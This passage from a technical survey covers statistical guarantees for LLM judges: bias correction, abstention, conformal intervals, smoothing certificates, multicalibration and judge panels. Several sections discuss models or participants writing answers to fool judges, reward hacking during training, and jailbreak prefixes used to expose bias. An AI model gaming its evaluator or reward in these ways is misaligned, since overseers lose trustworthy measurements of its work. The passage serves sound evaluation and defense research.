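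Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing the judge's rates between models, but a difference of zero doesn't make sharing them safe, because J doesn't distinguish between the judge's two kinds of error. If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.8 for the first model, and q₁ = 0.8 and q₀ = 0.9 for the second, J is 0.7 for both. If the second model's true accuracy were 60%, applying the first model's rates would give an estimate of 46%.

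Other methods that reduce the number of human labels needed rely on similar assumptions. For example, the test in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) applies to a comparison of two models only if the judge is equally accurate on both models' answers.

### Why a high agreement rate isn't enough

How often a judge agrees with people doesn't determine how far off its pass rate is, though developers often defend a judge by reporting its agreement. The judge in the running example agrees with the correct grade on 86% of answers, and its pass rate is only 2 points too high because its wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancel. Another judge with 86% agreement could have a pass rate 14 points too high if all its mistakes were passing wrong answers, or 14 points too low if they were all failing right ones.

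If a judge agrees with human labels at rate r, its bias can be at most 1 − r in either direction. Since the judge may favour one model and disfavour another, Dorner and colleagues show that it is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only when the gap between them is larger than 2(1 − r), which is 28 points at 86% agreement. This bound is far too loose to be useful for leading models, which often differ by only a few points or less. Agreement would have to exceed 99% for every model to guarantee the right order.

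A fairly accurate judge can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the judge grades models against the answers it would choose, and the models are right wherever the judge is right. The models can then improve only on questions that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each additional right answer as wrong, so the best model ranks last. This is an extreme case, but Dorner and colleagues also found a strongly distorted ranking of ten leading models on the MMLU benchmark when Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, supplied the answers.

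### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

PPI removes such bias from the average, but its savings are limited. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail grades, no unbiased method that learns only from the two sets of grades can make the labels worth more than

1/(1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the correct ones. A judge with ρ² = 0.5 can at best double the value of the labels, even if it grades a billion answers.

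They then show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the correct grades is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy. Debiasing such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of labels needed, because the labels have to measure the judge's mistakes. If those are as common as the model's mistakes, measuring them takes about as many labels as grading the model directly, although combining both kinds of information still helps somewhat.

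Suppose the model's accuracy and the judge's agreement are both 90%. What 100 labels are worth then depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes:

| The judge's mistakes | Bias in the pass rate | Value of 100 labels, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Fails 10% of all answers wrongly | −10 points | 180 |
| Fails 5% wrongly and passes 5% wrongly | 0 | about 125 |
| Passes 10% wrongly (it passes everything) | +10 points | 100 |

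A judge that is too strict is more helpful here than one whose errors cancel out on average, because every answer the strict judge passes is right.

In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, the gain from pass-or-fail grades was less than a factor of two except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its final answers raised the gain, which slightly exceeded two for a model about 5 points less accurate than the judge. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

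The ceiling depends on how hard judging is compared with answering. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the ceiling rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could make each human label worth up to four. A judge can make fewer mistakes than the model when checking an answer is much easier than writing one, for example when the judge has a reference solution. The ceiling is lowest for new models that are stronger than any available judge.

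### Letting a judge abstain

PPI corrects an average and leaves individual verdicts as they are. *Trust or Escalate* sets a standard for individual verdicts by keeping only those in which the judge is confident enough. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let f(x) be the judge's choice between two answers and c(x) its confidence. Given a target error rate α and a failure probability δ, they choose a threshold λ such that

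P( f(x) = human choice | c(x) ≥ λ ) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled examples. The "human choice" is the majority vote if several people judged the pair.

To find λ, they start with a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lower it step by step. At each step, they count how often the judge disagrees with people on the labelled pairs it would answer at that threshold, and calculate an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate. They stop before this limit exceeds α. With α = δ = 10% and 200 answered pairs, the judge may disagree on at most 14, or 7%, which leaves a margin of 3 percentage points in case the sample is unlucky.

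The guarantee holds for almost any measure of confidence, but a poor one makes the judge abstain more often. When asked how confident it was, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated how often it agreed with people. Jung and colleagues instead showed it five example preferences from each of five human annotators, one annotator at a time, and averaged its predictions. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the typical gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 22 points to 9.5.

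If a cheap judge isn't confident enough, the method passes the pair to a stronger one, and the last judge can abstain. Jung and colleagues tested a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of summaries, with 500 labelled examples, a 90% target and δ = 10%. The chain met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits and gave a verdict on 55.7% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo never met the target when it had to judge every pair.

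Abstaining can create a new bias in a comparison of models. Suppose one model wins 70% of 500 easy comparisons and 50% of 500 hard ones, so its true win rate is 60%. If the judge answers only the easy ones, the measured win rate is 70%, even if every verdict is correct. Dorner and colleagues warn of this effect. The developer can avoid it by having people label the remaining pairs, or a random sample of them. Bias can also remain under a guarantee of 90% agreement, because the other 10% of verdicts could all favour the same model.

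Jung and colleagues also calibrated the chain on answers from some models and tested it on answers from others. The chain still met its targets more than 90% of the time. This is useful evidence about ordinary changes of model, but not about models trained to fool the judges, because the test included none.

### Intervals for individual scores

Conformal prediction puts an interval around each score instead of withholding some verdicts. In its simplest form, the developer calculates the absolute error |ŷ − y| between the judge's score and the human score for each of n labelled answers. The developer sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin q̂. Each new score ŷ gets the interval from ŷ − q̂ to ŷ + q̂.

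With 99 labelled answers and α = 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that is 1.2 points, an answer with a score of 3.5 gets the interval from 2.3 to 4.7. The method requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the labelled and new answers would leave their joint distribution unchanged. The error on a new answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it falls within the first 90 with probability 90%. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the guarantee as

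1 − α ≤ P(y lies in the interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The upper limit also requires that no two errors are equal, but ties are common when all ratings are whole numbers. The lower limit holds even with ties.

This guarantee holds even if the judge is biased, but the bias widens the intervals. If the judge rates everything a point too high, the margin will be at least about a point. More elaborate versions can also move the centre of the interval, and Sheng and colleagues suggest using its midpoint as a less biased score. Their versions need the probabilities the judge assigns to each rating, which some commercial providers don't supply.

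The intervals can be too wide to be useful. When GPT-4o mini rated summaries from 1 to 5, one standard method gave intervals for factual consistency that were 1.15 points wide on average and contained the human rating 94% of the time. The intervals were 2.87 points wide for coherence and 3.53 points wide, almost the whole scale, for a set of mathematical solutions.

Some of the nine methods also fell well short of 90% coverage, and one averaged only 73% over 30 random splits of a small dataset. Bad luck alone can't plausibly explain such a low average, so the experiment probably broke a condition of the theorem, perhaps by using the same answers to fit the predictor and to set the margin. A developer should therefore check the coverage on labelled answers that weren't used in the calibration. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends these intervals to groups of judges.

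Coverage is an average over all answers, so it can be high even when the intervals fail completely on some of them. If 10% of answers contain an exploit and their intervals always miss, total coverage can still be 90%. Guaranteeing coverage for particular groups of answers requires further methods.

### Random samples and honest labels

All these methods assume that the labelled answers are representative of the answers the developer applies the result to. PPI needs a random sample from the same collection, and conformal prediction needs exchangeability. *Trust or Escalate* makes the slightly stronger assumption that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution. The sensitivity and specificity formula allows the share of correct answers to change, but the judge's error rates must stay the same.

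A developer can satisfy the assumption for PPI even if a participant has written the answers to fool the judge, as long as the developer draws the random sample for labelling after the participant has submitted all the answers. The judge's average error in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of its average error in the whole collection, whatever the answers contain. If the participant knows beforehand which questions the experts will check, they can answer those honestly and exploit the judge on the rest.

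This protection against deliberate exploitation needs more labels if the developer wants a worst-case limit. Each difference z − ẑ lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of quantities with a limited range, 1,000 random labels put the PPI estimate within 8.6 points of the true accuracy with at least 95% probability. Using the same labels without the judge gives a limit of 4.3 points, because grades range only from 0 to 1. The judge saves labels when its errors are reasonably rare, but an adversary can make them common.

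In training, the model's answers change with every update, so the developer needs new labels to keep the estimate valid. Even a perfect estimate of the average error doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the judge, because subtracting 10 points from every reward leaves the overrated answers just as far ahead. With prediction-powered inference (PPI), the developer can learn that the score has become misleading, but it is up to the developer to stop the run or repair the judge.

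Labels used to tune the judge are also unsuitable for correcting it. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* was overfitted to only ten tuning cases, so a correction based on those cases would have greatly understated its errors.

The human labels must measure merit. Lee and colleagues treat human grades as the truth and assume that annotators agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements. If experts wrongly accept 5% of all answers and make no other mistakes, the corrected accuracy will be 5 points too high on average, and more labels will only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The correction also does not remove any bias that people and the judge share. Dorner and colleagues point out that poorly instructed crowdworkers can also be biased, and that their grades then need correcting against better labels.

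## Guarantees over a class of changes or groups

Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's average score, but the average can be right while the scores for some answers are badly wrong. A developer who can't name the feature that sways the judge may still be able to describe a class that contains it, such as every edit that a certain random procedure can make, or every group of answers that a few measurable features can pick out. A limit proved for the whole class also covers the unknown bias if the bias belongs to the class. A wider class is more likely to contain the bias, but the limit for each member is usually weaker or harder to establish.

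### Changes drawn at random

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, apply this idea to models that write text rather than judge it. They start from prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. For example, two prompts might ask for the same sentence about a profession to be completed, once about a man and once about a woman. They put the same random prefix in front of both prompts, and a separate program, the bias detector, checks whether the responses treat the groups differently. The quantity they want to know is

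C = Pr[ D(L(P₁), …, L(Pₛ)) = 0 ],

where L is the language model, the P's are the prompts with their shared prefix, and D is the detector, which returns 0 if it finds no bias.

Nobody can try every prefix, so the method draws n prefixes independently and counts the unbiased results. From this count it calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains the true probability of an unbiased result with at least the stated confidence. If all n results are unbiased, the lower end p of a 95% interval solves pⁿ = 0.025. With 300 samples and no failures, p is 0.025^(1/300), or about 0.988, so we can be 95% confident that the model fails on at most about 1.2% of prefixes.

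Chaudhary and colleagues used 50 samples per certificate, so the best possible result, for a model that never fails, is an interval from 0.93 to 1.00.

They tested several kinds of prefix, including a string of random tokens and a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) with instructions from other jailbreaks mixed in at random. The table gives the average interval over 250 sets of prompts about professions.

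| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Interval with random tokens | Interval with mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.80–0.96 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.60–0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.22–0.42 |

An ordinary benchmark without prefixes would have found almost no bias in any of these models. Even with the main jailbreak in its original form, GPT-4 gave unbiased responses 99.9% of the time, so the random variations exposed failures that a fixed test missed. The models are old, and the figures are now useful mainly for demonstrating the method.

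The certificate is only as reliable as the detector, which agreed with people in 76% of cases. If that rate also holds for the certified responses, the share that people would call unbiased could be up to 24 points below the certified limit. *Lumos* (2025) builds similar certificates from random prefixes and also relies on an outside classifier to recognise bias.

An LLM judge would be easier to certify because its verdicts can be compared directly. A developer could change the supposed author's nationality, add the same random prefix to both versions, and count how often the verdict changes. The count would include changes caused by ordinary noise, so the certificate would overstate the bias rather than understate it.

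Chaudhary and colleagues note that their guarantee describes average behaviour, not the worst case. If the prefixes consist of five random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, a failure rate of 1.2% would still leave about 4 × 10²⁰ prefixes that bring out the bias, and someone who chooses the prefix deliberately needs only one. The certificate also does not cover edits that the procedure never makes, such as a new layout or a phrase at the end.

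The guarantee is also weak for rare kinds of prefix, even though the distribution includes them. If 5% of the draws contain a certain instruction, an overall failure rate of 1.2% allows a failure rate of up to 24% when that instruction is present, because the limit for a subset is the overall limit divided by the subset's share. A developer can add new kinds of change to the distribution without drawing more samples, but each kind then makes up a smaller share and has a weaker limit.

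### Every change within a set distance

Randomised smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee, so it also covers changes that an adversary chooses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the standard version for image classifiers. Their method turns a classifier f into a new one, g, which adds random noise to an image many times and returns the class that f chooses most often:

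g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Suppose f chooses the leading class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same class for every image closer to x than

R = (σ/2)( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier and turns a probability into a point on the standard normal curve. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5, it is about 0.64 when p_A is 90% and about 1.16 when p_A is 99%.

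The proof for two classes looks for the classifier that would be easiest to fool. If an adversary moves the image by δ, the noisy copies centre on x + δ instead of x, but the old and new copies still overlap. All that the developer knows about f is that it chose the leading class on a share p_A of the old copies. Among all classifiers that fit this fact, the worst one separates the classes along a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It chooses the leading class on a share

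Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

of the new copies. This share is above one half whenever ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the radius. Since the proof already considers the worst classifier, it needs no assumption about how f works.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of images, and both right and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%. For a radius of 3, the best choice was σ = 1, which lowered ordinary accuracy to 44% and certified accuracy to 12%. Even a radius of 1 is small, since an adversary limited to it can change 1,000 pixels by only 8 brightness levels out of 255.

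### Smoothing text

A developer can't add Gaussian noise to a word, so smoothing for text usually masks or replaces tokens at random. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, masks some words and replaces them with similar ones. The distance is then the number of tokens an adversary changes.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive a simple bound for masking. Suppose the method hides each token independently with probability β, and a share p_A of the masked copies gets a certain verdict. If an adversary replaces any d tokens, the share is still at least

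p_A − (1 − β^d).

With probability β^d, the mask hides all d changed tokens, so the classifier receives the same input for both versions. The bound uses the worst case whenever at least one changed token stays visible.

Under this formula, a judge that decides by majority would be hard to certify. Even if every masked copy of an answer passes, the share stays at one half or above only if β^d is at least 0.5. To certify a single changed token, the method must hide half of the answer on average. To certify 40 changed tokens, it must hide about 98.3%, which leaves about five tokens of a 300-token answer, too few for any judge to grade an essay.

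Chen and colleagues also smoothed safety detectors made by instructing language models to recognise harmful requests. Such a detector resembles an LLM judge with a single pass-or-fail criterion. For a detector based on GPT-4o, they certified robustness to an average of 2.02 changed tokens per request, using random replacement and a million random copies of each request.

That result depends on an extremely low threshold. The detector flagged a request if its average score over the random copies was above 0.0046%. When the researchers recalculated the results for six experimental set-ups with a threshold of 10% or 50%, the average certified radius fell to zero, both for hiding tokens and for replacing them. A safety filter can use a very low threshold if harmless requests almost never set it off, but a judge that compares two answers has to treat both alike, so its threshold can't be far from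 one half.

### Why distance is a poor stand-in for equal merit

A certificate for many more than two tokens could be a fault. Chen and colleagues point out that removing two words can be enough to make a harmful request harmless. A correct detector should then change its verdict, so its radius for that request can't be more than one token. From their annotations, they estimate that a correct detector could have an average radius of at most 2.12 tokens on their requests.

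The answers a judge grades have the same problem. In the explanation of why leaves look green, replacing "absorbs" with "reflects" changes one word and makes the answer wrong. If the judge's verdict on that answer were certified to stay the same when any one token changes, the judge would be certain to miss the error.

Turning an answer into a bulleted list keeps its facts the same but adds tokens throughout. A method that compares texts position by position counts almost everything after the first added token as changed. The edits within a short distance therefore include some that should change the verdict and exclude many that shouldn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that future methods may need a distance based on meaning. A distance based on merit would suit a judge better, but computing it would largely require the ability to assess answers that the judge is meant to provide.

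No published smoothing certificate seems to cover edits to the answers that an LLM judge grades. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) come close in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*, but they vary the parameters of a reward model instead of the text. In the training they study, a model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, so if the sign is wrong, training changes the answer's probability in the wrong direction.

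The reward model's last layer multiplies a list of features h by weights w. For answer j, with advantage Aⱼ, the sign stays the same for every change to w that is smaller than

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖,

where h̄ is the average of the features in the group. An advantage of 0.6 and a feature distance of 3 give a radius of 0.2. Training then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, so with ε = 0.05 this answer has three quarters of its usual influence. In tests on summaries and general instructions, the method beat the alternatives in most settings, as measured by a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for human opinion.

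The class here consists of all reward models that share the same features and have last-layer weights within ε of the original. If the features don't encode a factual error, no change to these weights can make the reward reflect it. The researchers also set ε from the radii in each batch, not from an estimate of how wrong the weights are. The radius therefore identifies answers whose sign could flip under a small change in the weights, but it doesn't prove that the other signs are correct.

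### Every group that a class of functions can pick out

Another approach is to look for groups of answers that the judge scores wrongly on average, without changing the text. It can't protect every possible group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of its own mistakes (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017, *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*). The developer therefore chooses a class C of functions, where each function c(x) is 1 if answer x belongs to a certain group and 0 otherwise. With 20 yes-or-no features, such as "has bullet points" or "cites a source", the class might contain every combination of up to four features being present or absent. That makes 87,440 groups, and the developer doesn't need to suspect a bias in any particular one beforehand.

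Let y be the correct grade and f(x) the judge's score, both between 0 and 1. The judge is multiaccurate if

|E[ c(x)(y − f(x)) ]| ≤ α for every c in C.

In a group that makes up a share γ of the answers, the average error is then at most α/γ. With α = 0.01, the limit is 0.1 for a group with 10% of the answers and 0.01 for all the answers together.

The combinations matter because biases can cancel when an auditor checks one feature at a time. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. In a population split evenly by race and gender, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women. A judge's biases could cancel in the same way across features that look harmless. Suppose it overrates long answers without citations and short answers with them, and underrates the other two combinations by the same amount. If the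 four combinations are equally common, separate audits of length and citations would find no bias.

Multiaccuracy still allows errors to cancel within a group. Suppose a judge gives half of the bulleted answers 0.9 when 0.7 would be right, and the other half 0.3 when 0.5 would be right. Its average error on bulleted answers is zero, although every score is off by 0.2. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, rules this out by requiring accuracy at each score level:

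|E[ y | c(x) = 1, f(x) = v ] − v| ≤ α

for every group in C and every score v, with an exception for very small sets. Among bulleted answers with a score of 0.9, the average correct grade must then be close to 0.9.

### The learn-and-correct loop

A developer can bring a judge to this standard without changing the judge itself. The procedure needs a set of answers with correct labels:

1. Calculate the judge's errors, y − f(x), on the labelled answers.
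2. Search C for a group, or a group within one band of scores, where the average of c(x)(y − f(x)) is at least α in size.
3. If the search finds one, add a small correction to every score in that group and return to the first step.
4. If it finds none, stop and use the corrected scores.

The loop can't run forever, because every correction reduces the squared error. Suppose the average of c(x)(y − f(x)) is at least α, and the correction adds α to the scores in the group. The new squared error is

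E[(y − f)²] − 2αE[c(y − f)] + α²E[c²].

The second term subtracts at least 2α² and the third adds at most α², so each correction lowers the squared error by at least α². The corrected scores therefore have no higher squared error on the labelled data than the originals. Since the squared error starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero, the loop makes at most 1/α² corrections, or 400 for α = 0.05. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use techniques from differential privacy to keep the loop from overfitting the labels as it reuses them.

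The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, checking a finished judge on one group to within ±0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 2,950 fresh labels. Checking all 87,440 groups at once takes about 12,050, roughly four times as many. Small groups require more labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues first give a simple bound for the loop, which they later improve. In the simple bound, the number of labels is proportional to log|C|/(α⁶γ⁶), where γ is the share of the smallest group, so halving γ multiplies the number by 64.

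### When the search becomes too hard

A computer can check 87,440 groups one by one. With 50 features and combinations of any length, there are about 7 × 10²³ groups. The number of labels needed would still be manageable because it depends on the logarithm of the number of groups, but no computer could check every group.

No shortcut is likely to work in every case. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a classifier for equal acceptance rates or equal false-positive rates is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning. In that problem, a program has to find a rule in C that predicts some labels slightly better than guessing, whenever C contains a rule that predicts them reasonably well. The two problems are linked because membership in a group that a classifier treats unfairly helps predict the classifier's decisions or errors. Computer scientists believe that weak agnostic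 learning is hard in the worst case even for simple classes, such as combinations of yes-or-no features. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for multicalibration.

Finding unfairly treated groups is hard in the worst case, but not necessarily on every dataset. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to search for such groups in data on crime in American communities, with groups defined by weighted sums of 18 attributes. They trained classifiers with roughly equal false-positive rates across the groups that the search could find.

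If a program checks every group and finds none that is badly scored, the guarantee covers all of them, up to sampling error. A fast approximate search can miss a badly scored group, so when it finds none, the developer often can't tell whether one exists.

### Multicalibration for LLM judges

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* applies multicalibration to judges that compare two answers. The judge outputs its confidence that people would prefer the first answer. A second program corrects this confidence using human preferences, the judge's original confidence and an embedding of the difference between the answers. It searches this representation for groups without being given a list of biases.

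The accompanying theorem covers groups that the program has never heard of. Leaving out some approximation terms, it limits the bias in such a group by

(calibration slack + λφ) / (the group's share),

where λ measures the part of the judge's error that the representation fails to capture, and φ the part of the group's membership that it fails to capture. Because the two are multiplied, the extra term is small if either of them is small. The program may be unable to tell which answers came from a certain model, for instance, and still correct the judge's preference for that model, provided that the embedding captures the resulting errors. If the developer names the group, φ becomes zero and only the calibration slack remains.

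In the experiments, the program did not receive the names of three well-known biases, but its corrections still reduced the judge's calibration error by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best existing methods in the comparison achieved 36%, 22% and 31%. Most of those methods use no human labels, so the comparison favours the new one, but it also beat simpler calibration methods that do use labels. Accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average. Naming the biases reduced the remaining length error by 32% on average.

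This is good evidence for biases that leave a trace in the embedding, as length almost certainly does. It is weaker evidence for a preference like the one for triple spaces, which might barely show up in an embedding. According to the paper, biases outside the representation may remain, and rare groups get weaker guarantees. The method also needs many labels to work well. The remaining position error was 2.8% on a dataset with 73,900 comparisons and 13.4% on one with 709, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

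A further result shows how large a judge's error can be on a group that the representation doesn't capture. Suppose a judge always reports 50% confidence in the first answer, and people prefer the first answer half the time overall, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. If the representation contains no information about a group that makes up 10% of cases, people could prefer the first answer every time within that group, and the judge's error there would be 0.5.

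### Every group above a given size

The same figures come up if the developer specifies nothing about a group except its minimum size. If a group makes up at least a share γ of the answers, its total error can't be more than the total for all answers, so

average absolute error in the group ≤ (overall average absolute error) / γ.

A judge with an average absolute error of 0.05 overall can have an average absolute error of 0.5 on a group that makes up 10% of the cases, if it makes no errors on the rest. For a group of 5%, the limit is 1, the largest possible error on this scale, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

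Knowing how much the errors vary gives a tighter limit. If s is the standard deviation of the absolute errors, the group's average is at most s√((1 − γ)/γ) above the overall average. With an overall average of 0.05 and s = 0.05, the worst group of 10% has an average error of at most 0.20 instead of 0.5.

Distributionally robust optimisation tries to lower this worst case directly. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all examples. The robust version minimises

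max E_Q[loss] over all Q in a chosen set,

where each Q is a reweighted version of the data. If Q may increase the weight of any example by a factor of up to 1/γ, the maximum is the average loss on the worst share γ of examples. With 1,000 labelled answers and γ = 10%, training concentrates on the 100 answers with the largest losses, and the result limits the loss of every group of at least 100 in that sample. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) uses this approach to protect groups that nobody has labelled.

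The guarantee covers groups that no feature could describe, so it is very pessimistic when people disagree. Suppose that for every pair, 70% of people prefer the first answer, and a judge correctly reports a confidence of 0.7. In 30% of the pairs, the person who supplied the label happened to prefer the second answer, so the error there is 0.7. The worst 10% of pairs therefore have an average error of 0.7, although the judge has no bias. Multicalibration avoids this because it averages signed errors over groups that the developer can identify from the answers, and this judge's errors cancel in any such group.

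Ono and colleagues describe AdvPO, a related method for reward models. It uses a reward model's training data to estimate a region of plausible reward functions, then trains against a pessimistic reward from that region. AdvPO hedges against errors in the reward model but doesn't protect particular groups of answers. It also needs that training data, which a developer who downloads someone else's reward model often doesn't have.

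### Choosing a class

| What the class contains | What the developer must specify | Human labels | What happens as the class grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | A procedure that produces them | Not needed if the test compares verdicts | The overall limit keeps its width, but rare kinds of change have weaker limits |
| All changes within a distance | A distance and a type of noise | Needed only to show that the verdict is right | The certified share falls with each extra token until it guarantees nothing |
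| All groups in C | The features or functions that define the groups | Needed | The number of labels grows with log\|C\|, and the search may become infeasible |
| All groups above a minimum size | The minimum share γ | Needed | The limit rises in proportion to 1/γ |

For a developer with a few thousand labels, the most useful class of groups is probably the one defined by a list of simple features and all their short combinations. It covers far more than an audit of named biases, and a computer can check every group in it. Without labels, the developer can only test how stable the verdicts are under random changes.

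Of the four, only smoothing covers inputs that someone chooses to fool the judge, and for text it covers only a few changed tokens. The limits for groups hold up fairly well if a new model only changes the mix of answers. Suppose α is 0.01 and C contains two groups, bulleted answers (10% of the total) and all other answers. The average error is then at most 0.1 in the first group and about 0.011 in the second. If a new model uses bullet points half the time, the average error overall is at most about 0.056, as long as the errors within each group stay the same. Training against the judge can break that condition, because the model may learn to write bulleted answers that the judge overrates much more than the old ones.

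## Methods without labels: comparing judges and reading activations

The limits on a judge's error in groups of answers all require human labels. A developer without labels can still compare the judge with others or, if its weights are public, examine its activations. Comparing judges can reveal a bias that only some of them have, even if nobody has described it, while examining activations can reveal a bias the developer has examples of. Neither method reliably finds an undescribed bias that all the judges share.

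### How UDA aligns judges

Judges differ in how they treat their own answers. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten language models answer 500 questions from the Arena-Hard benchmark and then judge pairs of the answers. Compared with the other judges, GPT-4o underrated its own answers by 38% and GLM-4-Flash overrated its own by 90%. Because these biases differ, they show up as disagreement between judges.

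UDA, short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, changes how a judge's verdicts become Elo ratings. In the ordinary system, each judge has a separate rating Rᵢ for every model i, and each comparison changes it by

Rᵢ ← Rᵢ + K(r − p).

Here r is 1 if model i won and 0 if it lost, p is model i's chance of winning under the current ratings, and K sets the step size. With K = 32 and two equally rated models, p is 0.5 and a win adds 16 points. UDA uses a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to replace r with a value between 0 and 1.

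The network's inputs describe how similar the two candidate answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same question. These inputs come from embeddings of the three answers. If a candidate closely resembles the judge's answer, the network can learn to give that candidate's win less weight.

Training pulls every judge towards the consensus G, the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings. It minimises

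α Σ‖R_b − G‖² + σ‖R̄ − G‖² + β Σ(1 − ρ(R_b, G)),

where R_b is the list of ratings from one batch of a single judge's comparisons, R̄ is the average of these lists, ρ is the correlation, and α, σ and β are weights. All three terms reward agreement with the consensus, and none contains a human label.

On Arena-Hard, the average standard deviation between judges fell from 158.5 to 64.8 Elo points. Zhang and colleagues then applied the trained network to 100 new questions for which they had human preferences. On these questions, the standard deviation fell from 194 to 71, and the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

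The plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings did even better, with a correlation of 0.89. A developer who runs all ten judges could therefore average their ratings, while UDA could help someone who wants to run only one judge after training. But these correlations are based on only ten models, so the 0.89 has a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 0.97. The judges also date from 2024 and early 2025.

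### Agreement without accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of UDA without the inputs about the judge's own answer. This version made the judges agree more, reducing the standard deviation between them further, to 66 points, but it also made them less accurate. Their correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, well below the 0.65 they had before any correction.

The researchers conclude that the network needs information about a judge's own style to discount it. But only one of the 1,539 remaining inputs changes when the two candidates swap places, so the network had little information about which answer was which, and this could also explain the result. The published list of inputs also omits the judge's verdict, which the network's output replaces. If the code follows the published formulas, the trained network mostly judges the answers itself from their embeddings.

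### Why a shared bias stays hidden

A simple model shows what a panel can and can't correct. Suppose judge j's score for answer x is

sⱼ(x) = m(x) + b(x) + eⱼ(x),

where m is merit, b is a bias that all the judges share, and eⱼ is judge j's own error. If these individual errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, then the average of k judges has an individual error of only σ/√k. The shared bias b stays the same size.

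With a shared bias of 0.6 points and σ = 0.6, the errors are:

| Judges | Remaining individual error | Shared bias | Total RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Disagreement can't reveal the shared bias either. The difference between two judges' scores is

sᵢ(x) − sⱼ(x) = eᵢ(x) − eⱼ(x),

and b has cancelled out. A panel that overrates every bulleted answer by 0.6 points disagrees exactly as much as one with no shared bias.

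The theorem behind UDA has the same limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that the sum of the judges' absolute biases can't rise in an idealised version of the method, where each judge's bias moves part of the way towards the panel's average. Suppose three judges overrate a model by 90, 30 and −30 Elo points. Moving each halfway to the average of 30 gives 60, 30 and 0, so the sum of the absolute biases falls from 150 to 90, but the average is still 30. If all three had overrated the model, the sum would have stayed the same too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that when most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, UDA may reinforce it.

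### How independent real panels are

Real judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 main items was the majority choice of 100 people. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the panel contains as much information as

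n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

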